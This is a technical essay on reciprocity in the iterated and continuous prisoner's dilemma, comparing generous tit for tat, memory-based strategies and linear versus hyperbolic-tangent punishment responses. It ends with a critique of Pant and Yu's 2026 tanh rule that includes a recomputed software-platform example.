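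Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generous and contrite tit for tat in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both did well when the researchers added noise to the second tournament. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat restored cooperation even more effectively among players who had. A third strategy, Pavlov, did not do well. It repeats its last move after getting 5 or 3 points and switches after 1 or 0. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake after one round of mutual defection, but against a partner that always defects, a Pavlov player cooperates every other round.

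In the reruns by Knight and colleagues, errors in 1% of moves reduced the programs' overall cooperation rate from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which resembles tit for tat but includes ways to escape alternating and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. The researchers caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, since many entrants would probably have added forgiveness if they had expected errors.

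The winner of the tournament with noise cooperated in only 61% of its moves, while tit for tat cooperated in 70%. More cooperation is not always better in a mixed field, because a program can also earn points by exploiting weak opponents. But generosity can raise a program's score even without errors. When Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies from a later tournament to the original field, a generous tit for tat that forgave a third of defections averaged 2.819 points, compared with 2.812 for ordinary tit for tat.

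### Longer memories

An agent that remembers several rounds can spread its punishment over them. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi and colleagues worked out how generous such an agent can be. They looked for partner strategies, which are never the first to defect and against which no other strategy earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. Their main results are for the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, and players who care equally about all rounds.

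The simplest result is for agents that count how often the partner defected in the last k rounds, without regard to when. After m defections, such an agent may cooperate with a probability of at most

1 − (m/k)·(c/b).

In the donation game, where a donor gives up c to give its partner b, generous tit for tat with a memory of one round can forgive up to a fraction 1 − c/b of defections. If b is 3 and c is 1, that is two-thirds. With a memory of two rounds and the same payoffs, an agent can cooperate with a probability of up to 5/6 after one remembered defection and up to 2/3 after two.

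An agent with a longer memory can punish a defection more mildly in each round, but the total punishment must be just as large. A defection saves the partner c and stays in the agent's memory for k rounds. In each of those rounds, it raises the partner's chance of losing b by c/(kb). The expected loss over the k rounds is therefore c, which cancels the gain.

Agents can also respond to the order of the partner's moves. An agent with a memory of two rounds has one probability of cooperating when the partner defected only in the last round, and another when the partner defected only in the round before. The average of these two probabilities must be at most 1 − c/(2b). Tit for two tats fails this test because an agent using it retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner can defect every other round without being punished. A delayed tit for tat, in which an agent copies the partner's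 move from several rounds earlier, passes.

In the researchers' evolutionary simulations, prompt punishment did better than delayed punishment, even though the conditions for a partner strategy treat the two alike. The strategies that evolved were not certain to cooperate even after full cooperation, and among such imperfect strategies, those that punished without delay were harder to displace. Longer memory also increased cooperation, but much less when agents only counted defections.

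When errors are extremely rare, almost all the partner strategies remain close to being best responses to themselves. At higher error rates, the researchers could prove this only for a narrower set of strategies in the donation game. With a memory of one round, the set contains only generous tit for tat with forgiveness of exactly 1 − c/b. A player facing this strategy earns the same whatever it does, so it neither loses by punishing a mistake nor gains by cooperating.

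Under the conditions that *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* gives for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that remembers two rounds can cooperate with a probability of up to 2/3 after a single defection, twice the limit for generous tit for tat. But it then has to punish with a probability of at least 1/3 in each of the next two rounds. With either memory length, a defection has to lead to an average of at least two-thirds of a defection in return, or defecting is advantageous. Under tit for tat, it leads to exactly one, which is why a single mistake can set off retaliation that continues indefinitely. An average response between two-thirds and one deters defection and lets the retaliation die out.

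## Linear and saturating responses compared

When agents can contribute partial amounts, an agent can answer a shortfall of 0.1 with a punishment of 0.08 or 0.12 instead of choosing between full punishment and none. That small difference can determine whether a feud ends, because each punishment may provoke the next.

### How the slope controls a feud

Suppose two agents, A and B, measure deviations from full cooperation, and each answers the other's last deviation d with a punishment f(d). Like tit-for-tat players, they treat a punishment as a new deviation. If A falls short by d, B reduces its cooperation by f(d) in the next round, A reduces its own by f(f(d)) in the round after, and so on.

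With a linear response, f(d) = gd, each reply is g times as large as the deviation before it. The deviations die out if the slope g is below 1, stay the same size if it is 1, and grow if it is above 1. The saturating response in the table's last column is f(d) = M tanh(gd/M). It starts with a slope of g and levels off at the ceiling M, because the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a slope of 1 at zero and levels off at 1.

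| Replies so far | Linear, g = 0.8 | Linear, g = 1 | Linear, g = 1.2 | Saturating, g = 1.2, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.49 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 6.19 | 0.66 |

A punishment of 6.19 is possible only with fines or other direct penalties. If an agent punishes only by withdrawing cooperation, its linear response rises in a straight line to 1, which is full defection, and stays there.

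A feud ends very slowly when the slope is just below 1. The replies fall below 1% of the original deviation after 7 rounds at a slope of 0.5, after 21 at 0.8 and after 90 at 0.95. The original deviation and all the replies to it add up to d/(1 − g), which is 2, 5 and 20 times the original deviation at these slopes.

If the agents have different slopes, the product of their slopes determines the outcome. When one agent has a slope of 0.8 and the other 1.2, two replies multiply the deviation by 0.96, so the feud dies out even though one agent always overreacts. *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy* (André and Day, 2007) describes the same condition for agents that set each contribution as a linear function of the partner's last one. If the product of the slopes is between −1 and 1, contributions settle where the two response lines cross. If it is above 1, they rise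 to the maximum or fall to zero, depending on the first moves. If it is below −1, which requires one agent to give less when it receives more, they cycle indefinitely.

Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018), in *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, prove a related result for agents whose contribution is a weighted average of the partner's last contribution and a fixed personal level, which they call kindness. If both agents' kindness equals full cooperation, the weight r on the partner's contribution equals the slope g. The contributions converge unless both weights are 1, in which case two agents that start at different levels swap levels forever. However, the model excludes overreaction because the weights cannot exceed 1.

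If the two agents differ in kindness, they still converge, but not to full cooperation. Agent 1 ends up contributing

((1 − r₁)k₁ + r₁(1 − r₂)k₂)/(1 − r₁r₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two levels of kindness. If these are 1 and 0.5 and both weights are 0.5, the first agent settles at 0.83 and the second at 0.67. The first agent withholds 0.17 in every round although nobody has made a mistake. A slope below 1 makes the effects of a past deviation fade, but it can't settle a disagreement about how much each side should contribute.

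Deterrence sets a lower limit on the slope g. A partner that holds back d for one round gains 2d points. If it then returns to full cooperation while the agent withdraws gd, it loses 3gd. At δ = 0.9, the deviation brings no net gain if 2.7g is at least 2, so g must be at least 0.74. A linear response with a slope between 0.74 and 1 therefore deters deviations of every size and lets feuds die out. Without discounting, the lower limit is two-thirds, the same as for the average response to a defection in the two-action game.

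### Matching that turns into escalation

People may respond with a slope above 1 even when they intend to match what they receive. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, asked six pairs of participants to take turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each trial by pressing on one participant's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons. Each participant was told to apply the same force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force nevertheless grew by an average of 38% per turn, with a significant increase in every pair. At that rate, it becomes about 13 times as large in eight turns.

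The researchers tested another 12 people individually to find the cause. A motor pressed on each participant's finger, and participants tried to reproduce the force by pressing on the same finger with their other hand. They consistently pressed too hard. When they controlled the motor with a joystick instead, they matched the force much more accurately. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movements will cause and weakens them, so a self-generated force feels about half as strong as the same external force.

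The sample was small, but the escalation appeared in every pair and the joystick test supports the explanation. The mechanism is specific to touch, so people may not misjudge contributions of money or effort to the same degree, and it has no direct counterpart in programs that exchange numbers. Still, an agent that underestimates its own punishments for any reason will have a higher slope than it intends. With a bias of 38%, an agent would have to aim for a slope between 0.54 and 0.72 to end up between 0.74 and 1. A single restrained agent also couldn't fully make up for a partner with a slope of 1.38. Even at 0.74, the lowest slope that deters, the product of the two slopes would be 1.02 and the feud would still grow slowly.

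### What a ceiling does to a feud

With a slope of 1.2 and a ceiling of 1, the saturating response produces a feud that settles near 0.66, where tanh(1.2d) equals d, whether it starts above or below that level. A deviation of 0.01 grows past 0.5 after 24 replies, so even a tiny mistake eventually causes the same feud as a full defection.

When only one agent made the first mistake, the two take turns withholding 0.66 and average 2.67 points a round. If both make a mistake in the same round, both withhold 0.66 in every later round and get 1.91 points. The level at which withholding settles depends on how far the slope exceeds 1. With a ceiling of 1, it is 0.37 at a slope of 1.05 and 0.96 at a slope of 2. Lowering the ceiling lowers this level in proportion.

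A cap on one agent's punishments also limits its partner's. If A never withdraws more than M and B responds linearly with a slope of 1.2, B's punishments can't exceed 1.2M. An agent can therefore protect itself against unlimited escalation without knowing or changing its partner's response.

The feud ends only if the product of the agents' response slopes is below 1 or an agent sometimes forgives. An agent forgives by answering a deviation with full cooperation, which gives its partner nothing to punish.

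Forgiveness works better when punishment has a ceiling. Suppose that both agents forgive one deviation in ten at random, as in generous tit for tat. Under the linear response with a slope of 1.2, each punishment is 20% larger than the last, while the chance that the feud continues falls by only 10% per reply. The feud is certain to end, but the expected total punishment is infinite because the rare long feuds become so severe. Under the saturating response, the expected total after a full defection is about 6.3. Any nonzero chance of forgiveness keeps the expected total finite under the saturating response, whereas under the linear response the agents must forgive more than one deviation in six.

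A small tolerance is another form of forgiveness. If both agents ignore the first 0.1 of every deviation and apply the saturating response to the rest, a feud that starts with a full defection ends after 12 punishments. The drawback of any tolerance is that a partner can hold back that much in every round without being punished.

### What a ceiling costs in deterrence

Suppose a deviation of size d gains the partner d points, and the agent's response then reduces the partner's score by 3 tanh(d) points. The table omits discounting.

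| Partner's gain, d | Loss from punishment | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | −0.89 |
| 1 | 2.28 | −1.28 |
| 2 | 2.89 | −0.89 |
| 4 | 3.00 | +1.00 |
| 10 | 3.00 | +7.00 |

The partner breaks even at a deviation of about 2.98 and gains from any larger one. The ceiling on punishment has to exceed the largest temptation the partner could face, with an extra margin if the partner discounts the future. When the gain is proportional to the deviation, as it is here, an agent only has to check the largest possible deviation. The punishment per unit of deviation falls as the deviation grows, so if the largest deviation doesn't benefit the partner, no smaller one does.

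Under a saturating response, a partner that has already decided to deviate has reason to go further long before it breaks even. Beyond a deviation of about 1.15, each additional unit adds less than one point of punishment, so a partner committed to a deviation of 1.5 would lose less by choosing 2. The partner also does better by combining its deviations, because two separate deviations of 1 bring 4.57 points of punishment, while a single deviation of 2 brings 2.89 and gains the same amount. Neither incentive exists under a linear response, which adds the same punishment for every unit.

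In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, a punishment capped at 3 points per round is enough to deter defection at δ = 0.9, because defecting gains at most 2. Where the stakes vary from round to round, the agent may not know the largest temptation in advance. It could punish for more rounds without raising the cap. Two rounds at 3 points each take away 5.1 points after discounting at δ = 0.9, but a mistaken punishment also lasts longer.

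Another option is to keep the stakes small at first. Under a strategy called raise-the-stakes, an agent starts by contributing a little and increases its contribution if its partner matches it. A new partner then has little to gain by cheating, and even a low ceiling on punishment can deter it. *The development of cooperative relationships* reports an experiment in which participants chose how much money to give a partner and the researchers doubled each donation. Participants behaved partly in this way. Their donations rose over successive rounds, both when the partner chose freely and when the partner was a confederate who always returned the same amount. They also tended strongly to match changes in what their partner gave, so they combined rising stakes with a graded response. However, the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes, and a ceiling that was high enough in the first rounds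 may later be too low.

### Three saturating shapes

The clipped line, min(gd, M), has the same initial slope and ceiling as M tanh(gd/M), but it reaches the ceiling at d = M/g, where the tanh response is only at 76% of M. A threshold response jumps from 0 to M when d crosses the tolerance.

Suppose again that an agent withdraws cooperation for one round, that its partner returns to full cooperation during that round, and that δ is 0.9. A good response should make every deviation up to full defection unprofitable, and a feud between two agents that both use it should die out. The second column shows the settings that meet both conditions.

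| Shape | Settings that deter and recover | Feud at slope 1.2, ceiling 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped line | Slope from 0.74 to just below 1, ceiling at least 0.74 | Settles at 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | Ceiling at least 0.94; at a ceiling of 1, slope from 0.95 to 1 | Settles at 0.66 |
| Threshold | None | Has no slope |

The hyperbolic tangent has a narrow range of slopes because it starts to flatten at small defections. The agent has to withdraw at least 0.74 to deter a full defection, and with a slope and a ceiling of 1 it withdraws only 0.76, so there is little room to lower either setting. Raising the ceiling above 1 widens the range of slopes, but the agent can never withdraw as much as the higher ceiling allows, so the response becomes closer to linear.

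A threshold response can't meet both conditions. The agent again has to withdraw at least 0.74 to deter full defection. If the tolerance is below 0.74, a partner with the same rule will punish this withdrawal in full, and the feud never ends. If the tolerance is 0.74 or more, the feud ends at once, but either agent can hold back 0.74 in every round without being punished.

The clipped line works best if the designer can set the slope precisely. The hyperbolic tangent is safer if the slope is higher than intended, because above a slope of 1 it produces a smaller feud than a clipped line with the same ceiling. At a slope of exactly 1, small deviations repeat forever at the same size under the clipped line, while under the hyperbolic tangent a deviation of 1 falls to 0.36 after ten replies and keeps shrinking. The hyperbolic tangent also has no corner, which makes it easier to analyze.

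### Which slopes survive selection

So far, the agents' response functions have been fixed. In several studies of the continuous prisoner's dilemma, they evolve instead, with more successful agents leaving more copies. The results mostly favor some generosity or a gradual response, but they differ on whether cooperation lasts.

Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled linear responses in the presence of errors. The cooperative strategies that could resist defectors made a high first offer, always offered more than the partner had offered in the previous round, and offered full cooperation only if the partner did. The last two conditions mean that the punishment for a deviation from full cooperation is always smaller than the deviation but never zero, as it is for a straight line with a slope between 0 and 1.

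Cooperation could emerge only if b(1 − p) > c, where b is the benefit of cooperating, c its cost and p the error rate. If b is 3 and c is 1, the error rate must be below two-thirds, which is a loose limit. If b is only 1.1 times c, it must be below about 9%. Meeting this condition doesn't make cooperation last. More cooperative strategies tended to displace those that resisted defectors and then gave way to defectors, so populations either cycled endlessly or settled into a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

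*Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* gives a different reason for generosity, which is that it raises contributions to the most efficient level. A generous strategy therefore earns the highest possible payoff against its own type, with or without noise. For example, if two agents start at 0.2 and respond with a slope of 0.8, their deviation from full cooperation shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64 and then to 0.51. With a slope of 1, they would stay at 0.2. Uncooperative strategies could still invade the generous equilibrium, and in simulations the outcome ranged from a stable mixture to complete collapse, depending on how much strategies varied through mutation. Cooperation was also harder to establish and maintain when each additional unit of help cost more than the last.

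André and Day reach a more favorable conclusion about cooperation. They consider pairs that interact long enough to settle at a stable level of contribution. If an agent's partner responds with slope g, contributing a little more costs the agent c and returns gb. When gb equals c, no small change in contribution increases the agent's payoff. Many combinations of slope and contribution are therefore stable in the usual sense, so this kind of stability does not determine the slope. In one of their examples, a contribution u costs u² and gives the partner 2u, and the stable contribution equals the slope. Agents with a slope of 0.5 then contribute half the efficient amount.

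Mutants can nevertheless invade most of these combinations. A mutant that differs only slightly from the rest of the population loses almost nothing against ordinary agents, so even rare meetings with other mutants can give it an advantage. André and Day prove that only a slope of exactly 1 at the agreed level, which they call perfect reciprocity, withstands every such invasion. This slope also leads to the efficient contribution.

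But at a slope of exactly 1, the players keep retaliating for a single mistake forever. In the same example, the payoff at slope g is 1 − (1 − g)² times the maximum, so a slope of 0.9 loses only 1% of the payoff and lets retaliation die out. Differences this small produce only weak selection for perfect reciprocity. André and Day acknowledge this, and also that random mutation almost never produces perfect reciprocity. In their simulations, they introduced it deliberately in 1% of mutations. They argue that it would arise more often in nature because it is a simple rule. For a designer who can choose the slope directly, going slightly below 1 is probably worth the small loss in payoff.

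They also propose a way to respond more gently without giving up perfect reciprocity. The agent moves its contribution only part of the way towards its partner's:

next contribution = own last contribution + h(partner's last contribution − own last contribution),

where h is above 0 and at most 1. At h = 1, the agent copies its partner. A smaller h smooths out temporary errors, and André and Day expect errors to favor it. By contrast, they reject a suggestion by Killingback and Doebeli (2002) that selection could favor agents that respond to their last payoff. At the efficient level, a small equal increase in both contributions leaves an agent's payoff unchanged, so an agent that looks only at its payoff can't match its partner's change.

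Gradual adjustment stops the oscillation, but contributions do not return to 1. If A mistakenly contributes 1 − d while B contributes 1, and both adjust with the same h below 1, they converge to 1 − d/2. Polevoy and colleagues show that, in general, the agents converge to an average of their starting levels, weighted toward the agent that adjusts more slowly. If A adjusts five times as fast as B, for example, they converge to 1 − d/6.

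Agents that already contribute the maximum can only err downwards, so repeated mistakes gradually erode their cooperation unless something raises it again, such as generosity or a fixed level of kindness. Polevoy and colleagues show that when one agent gives its own kindness some weight in every round and the other only adjusts, both converge to the first agent's kindness. If that kindness is 1, full cooperation returns, but if it is 0.3, both settle at 0.3 and get 1.81 points each.

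### Several punishers

When each agent's punishment has a ceiling, the total punishment can still grow with the number of punishers. If one agent's deviation affects five others and each can take up to 3 points from it, the offender can lose up to 15 points. This helps deter deviations that no single punisher could deter. But it also multiplies the punishment for small mistakes, since five agents with a slope of 0.8 have a combined slope of 4.

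If the offender answers each punisher separately, the group has five feuds between pairs, and each dies out as long as the product of its two slopes is below 1. The condition is much stricter when agents punish by withholding contributions from a common project, because everyone sees each withdrawal. If each of n agents responds with slope g to the sum of the others' shortfalls, a feud grows whenever (n − 1)g exceeds 1, so five agents would need slopes below 0.25. If they respond to the average shortfall instead, a slope below 1 is again enough. Polevoy and colleagues use this kind of averaging in their network model, where they divide what an agent receives by its number of neighbours. To limit the total punishment as well, the agents would need a shared ceiling, and each would have to know how many others are punishing.

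*Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (Park, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding up saturating responses can also support cooperation. Each agent in the model has a preference between cooperating and defecting that depends on the payoffs and on the preferences it observes in others. Each observed preference passes through a saturating function, which is the hyperbolic tangent in the paper's examples. The sum of these responses represents a tendency to reciprocate, so an agent faces the prospect that others will defect if it does. This social term is not a punishment in the sense of a lost payoff.

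In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 35 and mutual defection 5. A lone defector gets 40 + r and a lone cooperator −r, so defecting gains 5 + r whatever the partner does. The social term can add at most 20 points in favor of cooperating. When r is 20, the temptation is 25 and both agents end up defecting wherever they start. This is another form of the problem of a ceiling set below the largest temptation.

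At lower temptations, the model has two stable states, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the agents' initial preferences determine which one they reach. An agent that strongly favors cooperating can lead a partner that slightly favors defecting to cooperate, but if the partner strongly favors defecting, both defect. Giving more weight to the social term widens the range of initial preferences that lead to cooperation.

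A saturating response can sustain cooperation only if its ceiling is above the temptation and it rises steeply enough. With the simulation settings, the model's equilibrium equation has a cooperative solution only if the temptation is below about 15.3 points, roughly three-quarters of the ceiling.

The two states arise from the same slope condition as a feud. If neither action had an advantage, the neutral state between them would become unstable once the slope of the social term exceeded 1, and a slight leaning in either direction would grow until the response levelled off. In the feud model, the baseline was full cooperation, so agents could only deviate downwards and a slope above 1 was only harmful. Here agents can also lean further towards cooperation than their partner expects, and the partner amplifies that too.

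Park and colleagues also simulated 20 agents who could contribute to a common fund, which doubled the contributions and shared them equally. An agent gained 0.9 of its wealth by contributing nothing. Each neighbour whose preference it could observe exerted at most 10 points of social pressure, either to cooperate or to defect. An agent with a wealth of 40 therefore needed at least four cooperating neighbours to offset a temptation of 36. Agents cooperated more when they could observe more of the others and when the group initially favoured cooperating. With few connections, even agents who initially favoured contributing eventually stopped. An agent connected to everyone could still be pushed to defect, since 19 defecting neighbours can exert up to 190 points of pressure.

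## The hyperbolic tangent rule of Pant and Yu

In April 2026, Pant and Yu, of the University of Toronto, published a saturating rule as part of a series on relationships that mix cooperation with competition, such as the one between an app store and its developers. Like the smooth response in the previous section, the rule uses a hyperbolic tangent. The main difference is that the agent compares a partner's latest contribution with that partner's own recent average instead of with full cooperation. The agent also responds more strongly to partners it depends on and trusts.

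### Building the response

The agent first computes a signal s, the partner's contribution in this round minus the partner's average over the last k rounds. If the partner has averaged 0.8 and now contributes 0.5, the signal is −0.3. A negative signal corresponds to a deviation d of the same size. When the partner contributes more than its average, the signal is positive and the agent rewards the partner.

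Pant and Yu give several reasons for using the partner's own average as the baseline. It adapts when conditions change, so the agent doesn't need an outside standard. A partner that raises its contribution also raises its future baseline, which keeps the two from rewarding each other indefinitely. The window of k rounds reflects the limits of memory and attention, and they cite experiments in which people gave recent events more weight than older ones.

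The agent then takes tanh(κs), which always lies between −1 and 1, where κ sets how sensitive the agent is to small signals. This is meant to keep responses roughly proportional to ordinary deviations while preventing an extreme deviation from setting off unlimited escalation. Pant and Yu also appeal to experiments in which people punished defectors, but within limits.

In the third step, the agent multiplies its response by ρ₀D^η to account for its dependence on the partner. D is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent's goals depend on the partner, ρ₀ is the agent's general tendency to reciprocate, and η determines how quickly the response grows with dependence. Pant and Yu's reason for this step is that people react more strongly to defection by a partner they depend on heavily, because it does more harm.

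Finally, the agent multiplies the response by its trust in the partner, T, which also lies between 0 and 1. This factor comes from an earlier report in the series, in which Pant and Yu modelled how a history of violations limits what a relationship can become. Their argument is that people in low-trust relationships hesitate to return a favour because they fear exploitation. The complete response is

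λ · T · (1 + ωD) · ρ₀D^η · tanh(κs),

where λ is an overall weight and ω increases the effect of dependence further.

Dependence therefore enters the formula twice. Suppose the signal is −0.3, trust is 0.7 and the other settings are all 1, as in Pant and Yu's reference configuration. An agent with a dependence of 0.8 then responds with −0.29, and an agent with a dependence of 0.2 responds with −0.05, about one-sixth as much.

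The factor in front of the hyperbolic tangent is the ceiling M, and the slope g is κM. The weights can push the ceiling above 1. In one example, a strongly reciprocal agent's response is about −1.2. Trust and dependence raise or lower the slope and the ceiling together, and the response bends at a deviation of about 1/κ.

The meaning of κ therefore depends on the units of contribution, and Pant and Yu use several scales. When contributions run from 0 to 1, an agent with κ = 1 answers a full defection with 76% of its maximum response, and its behaviour is close to linear. When contributions run from 0 to 20, the same agent reaches 76% at a deviation of 1, a twentieth of the range, and its response is almost all-or-nothing. Their advice to use κ = 1 as a moderate default makes sense only for a given scale.

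The weight for dependence plausibly describes how people react, but it measures only how much the agent needs the partner. Deterrence depends on how much the partner needs the agent, because that affects how much the partner loses when the agent withdraws cooperation. An agent may therefore punish hard with little effect because its partner can easily replace it, or barely respond to a partner that can't do without it.

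### From the formula to an action

Pant and Yu add the response to the agent's utility, the quantity that the agent tries to maximise, rather than defining it as an amount of cooperation to withdraw. When the partner defects, the agent's utility falls, and the agent is then supposed to cooperate less.

That last step doesn't follow from the formula. The response depends on the partner's current and past contributions but not on the agent's own current contribution, so the term adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does in this round. The algorithm in the report has each agent choose the action with the highest utility for the round, given the others' actions and the history. Adding the same amount to every action's utility doesn't change which action is best, so an agent with the reciprocity term makes the same choice as one without it.

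An agent that looks ahead could still have a reason to cooperate. If it contributes more today, its partner may respond by contributing more tomorrow, which would produce a positive signal and raise the agent's later utility. The appendix mentions this channel. The proof that cooperation can emerge starts from a condition that includes the change in the partner's signal for each unit the agent contributes. In the next line this factor disappears, which amounts to assuming that the partner matches every extra unit in full and at once. The result is a threshold for the agent's tendency to reciprocate:

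ρ₀ > c′/(λT(1 + ωD)κ),

where c′ is the cost of contributing one more unit.

If the partner returns only half a unit for each unit, the threshold should be twice as high, and if it doesn't respond at all, no value of ρ₀ is enough. The partner's extra response would also be temporary, because the agent's higher contribution becomes its new average after k rounds.

The formula also leaves out part of the effect of dependence, D. The proof sets D to 1 for simplicity and later restores it in the factor 1 + ωD, but not in D^η. With a cost of 0.5, trust of 0.7, dependence of 0.2 and the other settings at 1, the printed threshold is 0.6. Including D^η raises it to 3.0, above every value Pant and Yu tested. Their proof that trust and reciprocity reinforce each other relies on the same assumption that an agent's own action changes the signal it receives.

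A simple way to repair the rule is to let the response change the agent's contribution directly. Pant and Yu do this in their simulation of the App Store, where each actor raises or lowers its cooperation level by a fraction of the response. In the rest of this section, a negative response means the agent withdraws cooperation, and a positive response means it adds some. Agents trained over many rounds may also learn to account for their partner's later reactions, which the next section covers.

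### The test of 15,625 configurations

Pant and Yu tested how much the results depend on the settings by giving each of six parameters five values and trying every combination. They set six targets in advance, along with the minimum share of configurations that had to meet each one.

| Target | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation emerges in a prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 97.5% |
| The response to a defection is negative | 95% | 100% |
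| Cooperation recovers within 2k rounds of a single defection | 80% | 87.9% |
| The response to a critical partner is at least 1.5 times as strong | 90% | 100% |
| Trust and reciprocity reinforce each other | 90% | 100% |
| The hyperbolic tangent stays between −1 and 1 | 100% | 100% |

The formula guarantees two of the perfect scores. The hyperbolic tangent of a negative number is always negative, and the function's values always lie between −1 and 1, so only a programming error could have made these targets fail. The target for critical partners was almost as certain to be met. The test compares dependences of 0.8 and 0.2, and the formula makes the agent's sensitivity 4^η times as large at 0.8. This factor is at least 2 for every value of η in the test.

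When base reciprocity and initial trust were both at their lowest values, 0.5 and 0.3, cooperation emerged in only 44% of configurations. There were 625 such configurations, so they must account for about 350 of the 390 failures. Cooperation emerged in at least 95% of configurations when base reciprocity was at least 1 and initial trust was at least 0.6.

Recovery was the hardest target to meet, and Pant and Yu say it required their full model of trust. The time allowed for recovery also depended on the memory window, k. A pair with k = 1 had two rounds to recover, while a pair with k = 20 had forty.

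A sensitivity κ between 1 and 1.5 gave the most robust results. At 2 or above, agents reacted to small deviations almost as strongly as to large ones, which could destabilise cooperation. At 0.5 or below, responses were sometimes too weak to sustain cooperation. This agrees with the general finding that a feud grows when the agents' slopes are too steep, although here the slope also depends on trust, dependence and the scale of contributions. A memory window of two to four rounds best balanced deterrence and recovery.

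It isn't clear which configurations these results describe. The main text lists base reciprocity from 0.5 to 2 and varies the overall weight λ, while the appendix lists base reciprocity from 0.2 to 1 and varies dependence instead. Both give the same number of successes. The 44% figure fits the values in the main text, but the advice about memory refers to windows of two and four rounds, which only the appendix lists. Pant and Yu also report that a high η lowers the emergence of cooperation from 92% to 85%, but these two rates cannot average 97.5%.

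In another 2,000 trials, the settings varied at random by up to 15% in either direction, and 94.5% of the trials met all six targets. The main results therefore don't depend on one finely tuned configuration. The very small p-values in the report add little, because the researchers chose how many configurations to test, and a finer grid would make the values even smaller.

In these experiments, Pant and Yu compare their rule with an agent that doesn't reciprocate, but not with a linear rule, an unbounded rule, or a saturating rule of another shape. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players contribute 0 and earn 0 without reciprocity, and each contributes 10 and earns 50 with it. This comparison supports reciprocity in general, but it can't show that a ceiling prevents escalation or that the hyperbolic tangent is a good way to impose one.

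Other experiments varied one factor at a time. When an actor cut its contribution from 15 to 5, a partner with a dependence of 0.8 reduced its own by 40%, and one with a dependence of 0.2 by 10%. Raising initial trust from 0.3 to 0.9 increased cooperation from 0.38 to 1.00. After a single defection, cooperation returned within about three rounds when k was 1, but had not fully recovered after ten rounds when k was 10. This last result is hard to reconcile with the definition of the signal.

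### How a partner can exploit the moving average

An agent that judges its partner by the partner's own average eventually accepts any steady level of contribution. Pant and Yu do not examine what a partner could gain from this, but we can work it out from their definitions. Suppose a partner has contributed 10 in every round, and the agent uses Pant and Yu's reference settings of k = 5 and κ = 1. The numbers below are values of tanh(κs), before the weights for dependence and trust are applied.

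If the partner drops to 0 for good, the average the agent compares it with falls from 10 to 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 0. The agent responds with almost −1 for five rounds and then stops responding, so it treats a partner that never contributes again the same as one that has always contributed 10.

A partner that defects for a single round does even better. In that round, the signal is −10 and the response is −1. When the partner returns to 10, its average is 8 because the defection is still in the window, so the signal is +2 and the response is +0.96 for five rounds. In total, the partner receives one unit of punishment for defecting and 4.8 units of reward for returning to its old behaviour.

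The moving average and the ceiling both contribute to this result. Under a linear response, the five rewards of 2 would exactly cancel the punishment of 10. The hyperbolic tangent compresses the one large punishment much more than the five small rewards, so for any window longer than one round, a temporary defection of any size brings the partner a net reward before counting trust and discounting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the response is closer to linear, and the net reward for a one-round full defection is only 0.23.

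The next table compares this baseline with a fixed one of 10.

| Partner's behaviour | Response with the partner's five-round average | Response with a fixed baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contributes 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops to 0 permanently | About −1 for five rounds, then 0 | −1 in every round |
| Drops to 0 for one round | −1, then +0.96 five times | −1 once |
| Drops to 0 every second round | Averages 0 | Averages −0.5 |
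| Drops to 0 every sixth round | Averages +0.64 | Averages −0.17 |

The partner can repeat the trick indefinitely. If it defects every sixth round, each defection leaves the window just before the next one, and the agent rewards the partner in the other five rounds. The partner gains from these rewards only if the agent can still raise its contribution, but even when the agent already contributes the maximum, it punishes each defection for only one round.

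A longer memory helps against a permanent drop but makes a temporary one more attractive. With k = 10, the agent punishes a permanent drop for ten rounds, but the net reward for a one-round defection rises from 3.8 to 6.6. With k = 20, that reward rises to 8.2.

The partner also has a reason to defect suddenly. If it lowers its contribution from 10 to 0 in steps of 0.1 per round, each of the agent's responses is mild, at about −0.29, but over about a hundred rounds they add up to −29. If it drops from 10 to 0 at once, the total response is only −5. Under a linear response, the two totals would be equal.

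### The software example recomputed

Pant and Yu illustrate the rule with a software platform and its developers, and the same problem appears in their numbers. The platform provider contributes the stability of its programming interface, measured from 0 to 20, and the developers respond with the quality of their apps. The memory window is four quarters. The provider keeps stability at 18 for a year, lowers it to 8 with a disruptive change in quarter 5, and raises it to 17 in quarter 6.

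Pant and Yu calculate a response of about −1 in quarter 5. A core developer that depends heavily on the platform cuts its quality from 14 to 6, and two less dependent developers cut theirs from 10 to 8. Their report gives the provider's average as 16.25 for quarter 6 and 16.0 for quarter 7. The correct averages are 15.5 (from 18, 18, 18 and 8) and 15.25 (from 18, 18, 8 and 17).

| Quarter | Provider's stability | Average of previous four quarters | Signal | tanh of signal |
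|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 18 | −10 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 17 | 15.5 | +1.5 | +0.91 |
| 7 | 17 | 15.25 | +1.75 | +0.94 |
| 8 | 17 | 15 | +2 | +0.96 |

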